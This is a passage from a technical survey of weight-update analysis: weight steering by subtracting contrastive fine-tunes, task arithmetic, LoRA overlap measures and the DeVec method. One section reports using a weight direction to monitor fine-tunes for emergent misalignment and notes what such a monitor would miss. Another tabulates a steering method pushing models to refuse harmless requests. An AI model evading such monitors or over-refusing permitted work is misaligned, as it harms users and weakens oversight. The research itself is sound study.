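w = (U⁺ − U⁻) + (E⁺ − E⁻)

The subtraction cancels the shared component S, including the model's general writing style. It keeps every difference between the two sets of answers, as with any control run on the same prompts. If the sycophantic answers are also longer, adding w will probably lengthen the model's answers. The subtraction also keeps seed noise from both runs.

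Using an opposite instead of a neutral control also has a drawback, because steering towards sycophancy with w means steering away from whatever the opposite prompt produced, which might be bluntness instead of plain honesty. Subtracting a neutral control run would leave only U⁺. But an opposite probably gives a larger difference relative to the noise.

With LoRA, one has to subtract the products, B⁺A⁺ − B⁻A⁻. Subtracting the B's and A's separately and multiplying the results gives a different matrix, with cross terms that are in neither fine-tune's update.

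Fierro and Roger compared weight steering with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. On sycophancy tests further from the training data than those in earlier work, weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of answers as well as their tone. They also trained a model on ordinary math problems, with no refusals in the data, and then tried to make it refuse harmful requests phrased as math problems. Weight steering succeeded, but activation steering built from the same refusal data failed. However, mixing refusals into the training data also generalised surprisingly far, so this experiment doesn't show that the subtraction is necessary. They tested only one kind of activation steering and checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

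They also used w to monitor training. They built an "evil" direction and measured its cosine similarity with the weight updates of models fine-tuned either on data that causes emergent misalignment or on control data. With a few exceptions, the similarity predicted which kind of data a model had trained on, without needing a prompt that made the model misbehave.

Subtraction is particularly useful for monitoring, because without it a monitor could flag any fine-tuning as the trait. Suppose that S has length 2, every specific component has length 1, S is perpendicular to all of them, and U⁻ is exactly −U⁺. A harmless fine-tune whose specific component is perpendicular to U⁺ has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the update of θ⁺, only because both contain S. Its similarity with w is 0, while a fine-tune that learned the trait has a similarity of 0.45 with w. Even with subtraction, the monitor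 gives only one number, and it would miss harmful behaviour that comes from the model's reasoning in a particular situation rather than from a trait that training strengthened.

### Refusing harmless requests

A later test of the method had less encouraging results. Kasliwal and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and another to comply with them, then added the difference between their weights to the original. They also tested the refusal fine-tune without subtracting anything. The table gives the percentages of harmless and harmful requests that Gemma-3-4B-IT refused, in that order. The original model refused 0.4% of the harmless requests.

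| Harmful topic | w at strength 1.0 | w at strength 1.5 | w at strength 2.0 | Refusal fine-tune alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 2.2 / 83.6 | 7.8 / 96.0 | 42.0 / 99.2 | 57.0 / 99.8 |
| Hate | 1.0 / 86.4 | 1.4 / 92.4 | 4.2 / 96.8 | 18.6 / 99.6 |
| Health | 4.2 / 47.2 | 40.2 / 89.0 | 89.2 / 99.0 | 83.4 / 99.4 |
| Legal | 3.2 / 23.8 | 34.4 / 81.8 | 86.4 / 96.6 | 90.8 / 99.2 |
| Sexual content | 3.6 / 83.0 | 32.2 / 99.0 | 82.0 / 100.0 | 68.6 / 99.6 |

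Between strengths 1.0 and 1.5, refusals of harmless requests rose by about 30 points or more for health, legal and sexual content. Kasliwal and colleagues call this a cliff, but they tested no strengths in between, and refusals of harmful health and legal requests also rose steeply.

The table includes the refusal fine-tune only at full strength, where it refuses nearly everything harmful, so the last column doesn't establish that subtracting the compliant fine-tune made refusal more selective. At strength 2.0, w also refuses 99.0% of harmful health requests, and it refuses slightly more of the harmless ones than the refusal fine-tune does. The main advantage of w in this table may be that its strength was varied. A fair comparison would scale the refusal fine-tune's task vector in the same way.

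There is also a reason to expect too many refusals. Both fine-tunes trained only on harmful requests, so their difference contains the contrast between refusing and complying but no examples of when refusal should stop. A two-by-two design could add this information, by training two more copies to refuse and to answer harmless requests:

(refuse harmful − comply harmful) − (refuse harmless − comply harmless)

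In principle, this cancels the general tendency to refuse and leaves the part that depends on harm.

Kasliwal and colleagues' solution is to restrict both fine-tunes to parts of the MLP output matrices that seem to cause refusals. For crime on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the resulting model refused 2.6% of harmless requests and 83.6% of harmful ones, compared with 15.4% and 86.0% when they trained those matrices without the restriction. The restriction didn't help for sexual content on Gemma-3-4B-IT, where the restricted version refused 3.2% of harmless requests and 74.2% of harmful ones, while the unrestricted w at strength 1.0 refused more of the harmful requests and nearly the same share of harmless ones. All of these results come from a single seed.

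### Whether updates add up in behaviour

Subtraction always works on the weights. For it to work on behaviour, the effect of U must be the same whether or not S is present. Writing f(x; θ) for the model's output on input x, this requires

f(x; θ₀ + S + U) − f(x; θ₀ + S) = f(x; θ₀ + U) − f(x; θ₀)

For small updates, the main difference between the two sides is SᵀHU, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. This term is zero if the model is linear in its weights. Otherwise two updates can interact even when they are perpendicular.

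Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, 2023) studied a related condition called weight disentanglement. It applies to tasks whose inputs don't overlap, such as photographs of cars and images of handwritten digits. A model with all the task vectors added must behave as if it had only τ_t on inputs from task t, and like the original model on inputs from none of the tasks. For pairs of tasks, they measured violations with a disentanglement error, which is how often adding the other task's vector changes predictions on each task's inputs, summed over the two tasks. For CLIP, the error was low near the original weights and rose when they scaled the vectors beyond their trained length.

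A model can be disentangled without being linear. It can respond to each task vector in a very non-linear way, as long as each vector affects only its own task's inputs. A linear model adds up the effects of all updates on every input, so one task's update may still disturb another task. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give the extra condition a linear model must meet to be disentangled. For every input x from task t, τ_jᵀJ(x) must equal 0, where τ_j is the vector of any other task and J(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. They expect this to fail when two tasks rely on the same internal features.

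Results on disentanglement therefore apply only partly to subtracting a control run. In contrastive steering, θ⁺ and θ⁻ train on the same questions, so their inputs overlap completely. A shared component should also affect every kind of input, which disentanglement rules out. Subtraction instead requires the additivity that comes with linearity.

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, prove that a fine-tuned transformer stays close to a linear approximation around its pre-trained weights if its layers are wide enough and the learning rate falls as the width grows. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. Real models may be too narrow for this result to apply, or their weights may move too far during fine-tuning. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied ordinary task vectors to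 the linear approximation of a small CLIP model, its average accuracy with all eight tasks added fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the non-linear part of the updates had contributed to accuracy.

Training the linear approximation itself made additivity hold and raised the accuracy of the eight-task model to 76.5%. According to Liu and colleagues, this can double memory use and make training two to three times slower. To improve disentanglement with less memory and computation, *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) proposes fine-tuning only the attention blocks.

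Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, compared these approaches on the same eight tasks. They also added a penalty to linearised training that discourages an update from changing the outputs on other tasks' inputs. It uses summaries computed from the other tasks' data in advance, so the data itself isn't needed during training. For the small CLIP model, which had 48.4% accuracy before fine-tuning, they measured the following accuracies after adding all eight task vectors:

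| Training method | Vectors at full strength | Vectors at the best strength |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.0% | 73.5% |
| Attention blocks only | 22.5% | 78.2% |
| Linearised | 76.7% | 78.8% |
| Linearised with penalty | 85.8% | 86.0% |

Eight ordinary fine-tunes, evaluated separately, averaged 90.9%. Adding the eight updates together at full strength made the model worse than it was before any fine-tuning. Part of the damage may come from the shared component, which would make this result weaker evidence against additivity than it appears. If each task vector is S + Uᵢ, the sum contains S eight times, and moving a model eight times too far in any direction is likely to break it. Subtracting the mean from every vector and adding it back once would avoid this repetition. Subtracting one control run from one treated run also moves the weights much less than adding eight updates, so Porrello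 and colleagues' result probably overstates the problem for subtraction.

Addition works less well as the number of tasks grows, even at the best strength. *Task Alignment* (de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 71.1%, 65.2% and 62.6% for 8, 14 and 20 tasks on a small CLIP model. The gain over the original model shrank from 22.8 points to 8.0 and 6.5, although the larger sets also contain different tasks.

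Liu and colleagues use another penalty, which pushes the columns of each update matrix to be perpendicular to one another. For a large CLIP model, it raised the combined model's accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2%. As a percentage of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy, this was a rise from 89.2% to 100.1%, which they interpret as a near-total absence of interference. But these figures imply that the separate models' own accuracy fell from about 94% to about 88%, so much of the relative improvement came from comparing the combined model with less accurate models.

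These training methods produce a different fine-tune, so they are of limited help in finding out what an existing one learned. Liu and colleagues' penalty also made the task vectors more perpendicular to one another, which is useful for merging but may suppress the component an analyst is trying to measure.

Behaviour can also change while a component stays in the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports an experiment that built a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The fine-tuning reversed 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%, even in runs where the behaviour largely returned to what it was before the edit. Finding a component in an update therefore does not show that it still affects the model.

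### Subtracting the wrong starting point

A task vector is only meaningful if θ₀ is the checkpoint (the saved weights) from which fine-tuning started. Wang and colleagues show what happens when it isn't. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base in four successive stages, on math, web-style search, e-commerce customer service and instruction following, with each stage starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. They then subtracted the original base model from each stage's final checkpoint and compared the results.

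Instruction training started from the e-commerce model, so the instruction-following vector contains the e-commerce vector. Their cosine similarity of 0.98 therefore does not show that the two stages taught almost the same thing. If the last stage added a step perpendicular to the e-commerce vector, a similarity of 0.98 means that the step was about a fifth as long as that vector. The search vector had a similarity of about 0.57 with each of the two later vectors because they both contain it. When Wang and colleagues isolated the reinforcement-learning step of each stage, the similarity between any two steps was at most 0.004 in absolute value.

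Mean subtraction gives even stranger results with nested vectors. Let δ₁ to δ₄ be the changes made in the four stages. The math vector is δ₁, the search vector is δ₁ + δ₂, and so on, so their mean is

δ₁ + 0.75δ₂ + 0.5δ₃ + 0.25δ₄

Subtracting this from the math vector leaves −0.75δ₂ − 0.5δ₃ − 0.25δ₄. The "math-specific" component therefore contains only the updates from the later stages, with their signs reversed, and nothing from the math stage.

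The same error is easy to make with downloaded models. Many fine-tunes start from an instruction-tuned model, and subtracting the pre-trained model's weights instead of the instruction-tuned model's adds the entire instruction-tuning update to every task vector. The fine-tunes then appear to share a large component, but it comes from the instruction tuning that preceded them. Subtracting one such fine-tune from another cancels this component, but comparing their task vectors does not.

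The near-zero similarities in Wang and colleagues' study were measured between isolated reinforcement-learning steps, so they exclude the supervised fine-tuning that began the search and e-commerce stages. The model learned to call tools in the same format in both supervised phases, so the updates from those phases may well have had a direction in common.

A weight update could also change an ability learned in an earlier stage, even when it was nearly perpendicular to that stage's update. Accuracy on Natural Questions, a question-answering test in which the model used a search engine, fell from 45.2% to 14.6% during the e-commerce stage. It then rose to 33.5% during the final instruction-following stage, which used only reinforcement learning and no search data. That stage's update restored more than half of the lost accuracy, although it was almost exactly perpendicular to the update from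 the search stage's reinforcement-learning step.

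## Measuring how far two updates overlap

Wang and colleagues found cosine similarities of at most 0.004 between the reinforcement-learning steps they isolated, and they conclude that each stage moved the weights in an independent direction. But two LoRA runs on identical data can also have a cosine similarity close to zero if they use different seeds. A measure of overlap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its value for unrelated updates and for two runs on the same data.

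### Three measures

The cosine similarity of two weight updates treats each matrix as one long vector. If the updates have singular values σᵢ and σ′ⱼ, output directions uᵢ and u′ⱼ, and input directions vᵢ and v′ⱼ, their dot product is the sum over all pairs of

σᵢσ′ⱼ (uᵢ·u′ⱼ)(vᵢ·v′ⱼ)

A pair of terms contributes to the sum only if its two output directions overlap and its two input directions also overlap. Terms with large singular values dominate the sum.

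Subspace measures compare only the directions of the two updates. Let the columns of U be the k leading output directions of one update, and the columns of V those of the other. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle, up to θₖ, is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already matched. The same method works for input directions.

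The normalised overlap combines these angles into one number:

‖UᵀV‖²_F / k = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

Here ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose an update is u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ, where all the u's are perpendicular to one another and so are all the v's. The table compares it with four other updates, using two directions on each side.

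| Other update | Cosine | Output overlap | Input overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| u₂v₁ᵀ + u₁v₂ᵀ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u₃v₁ᵀ + u₄v₂ᵀ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10u₁v₁ᵀ + 0.1u₃v₃ᵀ | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the second update exactly reverses the first, but the subspaces are the same. Training one model to refuse harmful requests and another to comply with them might produce such a pair. In the second row, both updates use the same directions but connect them differently, so the same input has a different effect. In the last row, nearly all of the other update lies along a shared direction, but the overlap is only 0.5 because this measure gives a tiny direction as much weight as a large one. Principal angles have the same limitations as the normalised overlap, though they show whether the overlap comes from one well-matched direction or many poorly matched ones. None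 of the three measures depends on the total size of an update, so size has to be reported separately.

### The level expected by chance

Even random subspaces overlap a little. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in d dimensions add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. Its projection onto a fixed k-dimensional subspace therefore has an average squared length of k/d. Each of the k columns of V contributes k/d to ‖UᵀV‖²_F on average, so the total averages k²/d, and dividing by k gives a chance level of k/d.

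For 8 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.002. When k is much smaller than d, the standard deviation around it is roughly √2/d, or 0.0003 here. An overlap of 0.01 would be far above chance, but the subspaces would still be almost perpendicular. The chance level rises with the number of directions. With 256 directions in 768 dimensions it is 0.33, so an overlap of 0.3 would not be evidence that the updates share anything.

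Cosines have a much lower chance level because a flattened update has so many entries. Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, give the average absolute cosine of two random vectors with D entries as about √(2/(πD)). This is about 0.0002 for their adapters, which change 24 matrices of 768 by 768.

### Why LoRA factors cannot be compared one by one

With LoRA, it is tempting to compare the A matrices of two adapters with each other, and then the B matrices. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-MoE*, explain why this fails. For any invertible r-by-r matrix R,

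BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

The factors BR and R⁻¹A can be very different from B and A, but they give the same update. If R is −I, for example, both factors change sign, so the cosine between the old and new A is −1 even though the model is unchanged.

The row space of A (all the combinations of its rows) contains the update's input directions, and the column space of B contains its output directions. Neither depends on R, so one can compare these spaces instead. To find which directions matter most, one has to decompose the product BA, because the singular values of B alone depend on R.

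Du, He and Feng (2026) show in *What Should Federated LoRA Share?* how misleading the raw factors can be. They trained rank-8 adapters for the language model RoBERTa on different portions of one dataset, drawing a new initial A for each adapter. The B matrices had an average cosine of −0.0016, which suggests no similarity, but their column spaces had an overlap of 0.18 to 0.19, against a chance level of 0.01. The adapters had learned partly similar output directions but expressed them in different coordinates.

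### Similarity inherited from the seed

Comparing row spaces solves the problem of coordinates, but the row space of A may depend little on the data. A starts random and B starts at zero. The gradient of A is proportional to B, so A doesn't change in the first step and changes slowly while B is small. Two adapters with the same initial A can therefore end training with nearly the same A, whatever they learned.

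Earlier work had taken the similarity of A matrices across tasks as a sign of shared knowledge. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (Ban and Ji, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B separately on classification and summarisation. The A matrices were highly similar when the two runs had the same seed, but had little in common when the seeds differed, even between two runs on the same task. With different seeds, the B matrices were relatively more similar, and about equally so whether the tasks were the same or different.

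Du and colleagues measured this effect in a RoBERTa experiment. The row spaces of A had an overlap of 1.0000 when the adapters shared an initial A and 0.0105 when they did not. The chance level for 8 directions in 768 dimensions is 0.0104, so all of the apparent agreement came from the initialisation. B starts at zero, so it has no random initial directions, and the overlap between its column spaces was between 0.18 and 0.20 in both cases.

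That experiment used only 200 training steps of plain gradient descent, which may have moved A less than usual. Du and colleagues also trained rank-4 adapters for GPT-2, again for 200 steps but with AdamW, a more widely used optimiser. The tasks were to identify either the sentiment or the tense of sentences that reviewed either films or products. The table gives the overlap between the row spaces of A.

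| Pair of adapters | Same initial A | Different initial A |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, same type of review | 0.941 | 0.081 |
| Same task, different type of review | 0.908 | 0.069 |
| Different task, same type of review | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Different task, different type of review | 0.822 | 0.036 |

The 0.822 overlap in input directions comes mostly from the shared seed. With different initial matrices, the same comparison gives 0.036. This is still about seven times the chance level of 0.005, and pairs trained on the same task overlap about twice as much as pairs trained on different tasks, so A does learn a little from the data.

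### Reading an overlap between a floor and a ceiling

The GPT-2 results suggest a general procedure:

1. Choose the layer, the side (input or output) and the number of directions before looking at the results.
2. Find the floor, which is the overlap of random subspaces. This is k/d for the normalised overlap, and simulation can supply it for more complicated measures.
3. Find the ceiling by training on the same data with different seeds, including a new initial A each time.
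4. Measure the overlap between fine-tunes on different data, also with different seeds.
5. Calculate (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For the GPT-2 adapters, the pairs with the same task and type of review can stand in for the ceiling. They trained on different sentences, so the true ceiling may be slightly higher. Changing the type of review leaves the overlap 84% of the way from floor to ceiling. Changing the task leaves it at 44%, and changing both leaves it at 40%. The 40% is a rough estimate of how much of the reproducible overlap in input directions these fine-tunes share regardless of content. Part of it presumably comes from the prompts, which had the same format for both tasks. An analyst who compared 0.036 with a perfect score of 1 would have missed this shared component.

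The cosine allows a more exact correction. In the additive model, each run's update is the average over seeds plus independent noise. If c_A and c_B are the cosines between repeated runs on datasets A and B, then the cosine between the two average updates is approximately

observed cosine / √(c_A × c_B)

An observed cosine of 0.1 is corrected to 0.5 if repeated runs on each dataset have a cosine of 0.2 with each other. The correction is unreliable when this ceiling is very low, because it multiplies any error in the observed cosine by a large factor. How to interpret the cosine of 0.004 between training stages depends on the ceiling. If two runs of the same stage with different seeds had a cosine of 0.9, the stages moved the weights in unrelated directions. If they had a cosine of 0.01, the average updates of the two stages could have a cosine of 0.4.

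### How well repeated runs agree

Three studies report the cosine between LoRA updates trained from the same model on the same data with different seeds. Watanabe and colleagues trained image classifiers based on CLIP. Park and Cho (*Platonic Task Arithmetic*, 2026) did the same with larger CLIP-type models. Ying, Sun and colleagues (*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, 2026) adapted Qwen3-Omni, a model that handles text, audio and video, to predict the brain activity of people watching television.

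| Study | LoRA rank | Passes through the data | Cosine between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 16 | 4 to 76 | 0.424 |
| Park and Cho | 4 | 1 to 3 | 0.14 to 0.24 |
| Ying and colleagues | 16 | 1 | 0.026 |

Ying and colleagues attribute their low figure to the random initialisation of A. The rows of the update BA lie in the row space of A, which changes little during training, so two seeds give nearly perpendicular updates regardless of what the adapters compute.

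If A doesn't move, a rough calculation gives a cosine of about r divided by the input dimension between LoRA updates from two seeds. Let G be the change that a small step of full fine-tuning would make to the weight matrix. Starting from B = 0, LoRA's first step changes the matrix by an amount proportional to GAᵀA. Multiplying by AᵀA roughly projects G onto the r random input directions in A. These directions differ between seeds, so each seed's update is roughly a different random projection of the same G.

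This would be 16/768, or 0.02, for the adapters of Watanabe and colleagues, and about 4/1,024, or 0.004, for models of the width that Park and Cho used. The actual cosines in both studies are far higher, so training must have turned the A matrices towards common directions. Longer training would turn them further, which fits the order of the three results. But the studies also differ in model size, rank, task and learning rate, and any of these could explain the order. There is probably no standard ceiling, so researchers have to measure it for their own training recipe.

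Such low cosines are a serious problem for subtracting weight updates. If two equally long updates have a cosine of c, their difference is √(2(1 − c)) times as long as either one. This is 1.07 for c = 0.424 and 1.40 for c = 0.026. So even when the treated and control runs use identical data, subtracting one update from the other leaves a "specific component" that is longer than either update and consists entirely of seed noise.

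Averaging updates over seeds reduces noise, but sometimes takes too many runs to be practical. If the updates from repeated runs have a cosine of c with each other, the reproducible part makes up a fraction c of an update's squared length. The noise in an average of n runs falls to the size of the reproducible part when n is about (1 − c)/c, which is one or two runs at a cosine of 0.424 and 37 at 0.026.

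Giving the treated and control runs the same initial A is a remedy that takes less compute. If A changes little during training, the difference between the updates is close to (B_treated − B_control)A, and whatever both B matrices learned can cancel. Sharing the initial A does little to remove other seed noise, and the result still describes the specific component only within the input directions that one random A contains. It also makes the overlap between the two updates useless as evidence of shared learning, so overlap should be measured on separate runs with different initial A matrices.

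### The same function from different weights

Two weight updates can be nearly perpendicular and still have almost the same effect on a model. Park and Cho measured how fine-tuning changed the similarity between images and text labels, recording the change for every image-label pair. For two runs on the same task with different seeds, these tables of changes had a cosine of 0.93 to 0.97, while the weight updates had a cosine of only 0.14 to 0.24.

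Ying and colleagues measured the agreement at successive stages of the model, using 15 seeds. The cosine was 0.026 for the weights and 0.151 for the change in a single adapted module's output. For the change in the model's internal features, it was 0.355 after one layer, 0.595 after sixteen layers and 0.860 at the layer they used for predictions. The resulting changes in predicted brain activity had a correlation of 0.934. The researchers also tested whether the agreement rose because independent noise in each layer was averaging out. That would have raised it to between 0.82 and 0.87 by the eighth layer, but the measured value was 0.43 to 0.54, so something else must account for much of the rise.

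Part of the explanation is that the weights contain many directions that the model's activations rarely use. For two updates ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, the average squared difference in their outputs is

average of ‖(ΔW₁ − ΔW₂)h‖²

where h is the activation vector entering the layer. A large difference between the updates has no effect on the output if it lies in directions where h is always close to zero.

Du and colleagues multiplied each update by Σ^{1/2} before measuring overlap, where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over the layer's inputs h. This gives more weight to input directions with large activations. For RoBERTa adapters with different initial A matrices, the leading input direction of the weighted updates had an average overlap of 0.81 and accounted for about 97% of the adapters' effect on the layer's output.

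The overlap expected by chance also depends on the measure. For one direction in 768 dimensions, it would be 0.001. But when Du and colleagues replaced the learned input directions with random ones and kept the weighting by activations, the overlap was still 0.25, because the weighting pulls every update towards the same few directions. The learned directions overlap clearly more than this, but the difference is much smaller than a comparison with 0.001 would suggest. In GPT-2, the overlap was about 0.65 to 0.67 for pairs of adapters trained on different tasks, and about 0.2 higher on average for pairs trained on the same task. Most of the overlap therefore has little to do with which task the adapters learned.

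High functional agreement is established only for the inputs researchers test. Park and Cho compared models trained with different seeds on images and labels from the training task, where training pushes all runs towards the same answers. Two fine-tuned models could agree on those inputs but behave differently on unrelated ones, where unwanted effects of fine-tuning often appear.

Low overlap in the weights doesn't rule out a common update either, because separate training can fail to find one that exists. Watanabe and colleagues trained adapters for seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different pre-training. For the same task, adapters for different models had an average absolute cosine of 0.0013, and adding the other six models' adapters to a model changed its accuracy by only 0.06 points on average. But a single adapter trained on all seven models at once reached 89.3% accuracy,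 compared with 90.3% for separate adapters and 59.9% for no adapter.

### Do all fine-tunes share one subspace?

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks with the same architecture converge to a common low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their data or initialisation. Their largest test on language models used 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task. They stacked the corresponding LoRA matrices from all the adapters, subtracted the mean and found the directions with the most variance. In every layer, 16 or fewer directions accounted for most of the variance. Adapters projected onto these directions still performed well, including adapters that were not used to find them.

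They compared this result with two baselines: a reference curve for models with independent subspaces, and adapters rebuilt without the leading components. The rebuilt adapters performed far worse. Both comparisons show that the leading directions are special, but they don't explain why. If all 500 adapters had started from the same A and barely changed it, the stacked A matrices would also have had a few dominant directions, and adapters rebuilt without them would also have performed badly.

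This is a realistic possibility because the 500 adapters come from a single earlier collection, so they probably share a recipe and could plausibly share a seed. Subtracting the mean might not remove the problem. When the algorithm decomposes only the input side of a matrix, it subtracts a single row, the average of every row of every adapter. If the adapters had rank 16 and identical A matrices, this would still leave 15 shared directions. When the algorithm decomposes both sides, it subtracts the average A matrix, which would leave no shared directions in this example.

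A similar problem affects their tests on fully fine-tuned models, such as 50 versions of LLaMA3-8B, where they decompose the weights instead of the updates. If those models were all fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, subtracting one average row would leave most of the pre-trained matrix in every model. The models would then appear to share a subspace even if their updates were all perpendicular.

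Nine image models trained separately from scratch provide better evidence, since they share no pre-trained weights. After projection onto a shared subspace, these models kept an average accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals. But this result concerns whole networks, so it can't establish that fine-tuning updates share anything. Kaushik and colleagues leave experiments that isolate individual factors to future work. For LoRA, an obvious one is to repeat the analysis with a new initial A for every adapter. Reporting the results for B separately would also help, because B has no random initial directions.

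Public fine-tunes seem to point the other way. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged up to 12 publicly available fine-tunes for each of four Llama and Qwen models. One of their methods, Model Stock, moves from the base model towards the average of N fine-tunes by a fraction

t = N cos θ / (1 + (N − 1) cos θ)

where θ is the average angle between the updates. They found that the merged weights stayed very close to the base model. For 12 equally long updates with a cosine of 0.1, the formula would move the model by 24% of the length of one update, and with a cosine of 0.01 by only 3%. Their observation therefore suggests cosines close to zero, although it is an indirect way to measure them.

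This interpretation also fits their finding that adding all 12 updates at full strength made the models slightly better on average. That improvement would be unlikely if the sum contained a large shared component 12 times.

Near-zero cosines are still consistent with the universal subspace. Any update confined to 16 input directions and 16 output directions has the form UCVᵀ, where the columns of U are now the output directions, the columns of V are the input directions, and C is a 16-by-16 matrix of coordinates. C has 256 entries, so 256 mutually perpendicular updates fit in the same pair of subspaces. Two random updates of this form would have an absolute cosine of about 0.05 but an overlap of 1. The cosines also don't show how much of the disagreement is seed noise, because public fine-tunes rarely come with repeated runs, whose cosines could serve as a ceiling.

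Even when two updates really do share a subspace, they may not have learned the same thing. In *CoRe-MoE*, Liu and colleagues took input and output directions from adapters trained to classify images, froze them, and trained only the coordinates C on later tasks. This performed almost as well as ordinary LoRA on questions about scientific figures and on visual arithmetic. Using coordinates learned for image captioning instead lowered performance, so the directions were reusable across tasks but the coordinates were task-specific.

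Directions that can be reused across tasks may not reflect anything the tasks have in common. LoRA adapters learn well even when the matrix A stays close to its random initialization, so random input directions seem to be good enough for many tasks. To show that a set of directions captures something shared, one would have to compare it with an equal number of frozen random directions.

If 16 directions do contain most of the content of all 500 Mistral adapters, they also contain most of the differences between them. Subtracting everything in those directions to remove the "shared" component would therefore remove most of what each adapter learned from its dataset.

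## Splitting weight updates into a common subspace and remainders

Subtracting a control run or a pool mean treats the shared component as one fixed vector. The methods in this section instead find a common subspace, project each update onto it, and take the remainder as the dataset-specific component. The two parts always add up to the original update, and the choice of shared directions determines how it is split. Researchers designed most of these methods to edit or merge models, and have tested them mainly by how well the resulting models perform.

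### The DeVec algorithm

Damirchi and colleagues call their method DeVec. It treats each weight matrix separately and has five steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each update, ΔWᵢ = UᵢΣᵢVᵢᵀ. The columns of Uᵢ are the update's output directions.
2. Form the projector Pᵢ = UᵢUᵢᵀ, which projects vectors onto the update's output space.
3. Multiply the projectors together.
4. Find the eigenvectors of the product, which are the directions that it only stretches or shrinks. Keep those with an eigenvalue (the stretching factor) above 0.85, and put them in the columns of a matrix Z.
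5. The shared component of update i is ZZᵀΔWᵢ, and the specific component is ΔWᵢ − ZZᵀΔWᵢ.

A direction that lies in every update's output space passes through all the projectors unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. With two updates, the eigenvalues are the squared cosines of the principal angles between their output spaces. The threshold is 0.85 instead of 1 because fine-tunes rarely align perfectly. For two updates, this corresponds to an angle of 22.8°.

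Suppose that two equally long updates each write to a single output direction. If the directions are 20° apart, the eigenvalue of P₁P₂ is cos²20° = 0.883, and DeVec counts them as shared. At 25°, it is 0.821, and DeVec treats both updates as entirely specific. In the 20° case, the eigenvector of P₁P₂ is the first update's own direction, so the first update has no specific component, while the second has one that is 34% as long as the update. Multiplying the projectors in the opposite order swaps these results.

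Like the normalised overlap of output directions, DeVec ignores input directions and signs, so it can count two updates as fully shared even if their effects are exactly opposite.

### Problems with rank and order

The projectors also don't depend on the singular values, so a very weak output direction counts as much as a strong one. This is a serious problem for full fine-tuning. An update that changes every weight in a square matrix almost always has full rank, so its output directions span the whole space and UᵢUᵢᵀ is the identity matrix. If all the updates are like this, every eigenvalue is 1, and DeVec assigns everything to the shared component.

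DeVec therefore needs a rank cut-off to discard weak directions before forming the projectors. Damirchi and colleagues don't give one, although their pool includes fully fine-tuned models such as Llama-2-Chat. They describe the eigenvalue threshold as the method's only variable.

The cut-off must also be low enough to prevent chance matches. If two random subspaces each fill a fraction α of a large space (up to one half), their best-aligned directions have a squared cosine of about 4α(1 − α), which exceeds 0.85 once α is above 0.31. Keeping 256 directions out of 4,096 is safe because it gives only 0.23. But some MLP matrices in Llama-2-7B have 11,008 rows and 4,096 columns, so full-rank updates fill 37% of the output space. Two unrelated updates would then reach 0.93, and DeVec would wrongly identify some of their directions as shared.

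With four or more updates, the order of multiplication can decide whether a direction counts as shared. For example, if two updates each write only to direction a and two only to direction b, 20° away, the order a, a, b, b gives an eigenvalue of 0.883, and the direction counts as shared. The order a, b, a, b gives 0.780, and all four updates count as specific. With two or three projectors, the order affects only the eigenvectors. The eigenvectors of a longer product are also not perpendicular in general, so ZZᵀ is not a true projection unless one makes them perpendicular first.

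The threshold also becomes stricter as the product gets longer. Three directions that are each 20° from the other two give an eigenvalue of 0.830, so DeVec would count them as specific, even though any two of them would pass the threshold.

Damirchi and colleagues mostly avoid multiplying many projectors together. In their merging experiments they look for shared components in pairs of updates, and in their toxicity experiment they apply the method repeatedly to compare the toxic update with others. Comparing updates in pairs removes components that only some of the fine-tunes share, whereas a product of all the projectors, like JIVE, leaves them in the specific part.

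### Averaging the projectors

For K updates, the JIVE model is

A_k = UV_kᵀ + U_kW_kᵀ + E_k

The columns of U are the shared output directions, and V_k describes how update k uses them. U_k contains the update's individual directions, W_k describes how it uses those, and E_k is noise. The most important condition here for making this split unique is that no direction may be common to all the updates' individual parts.

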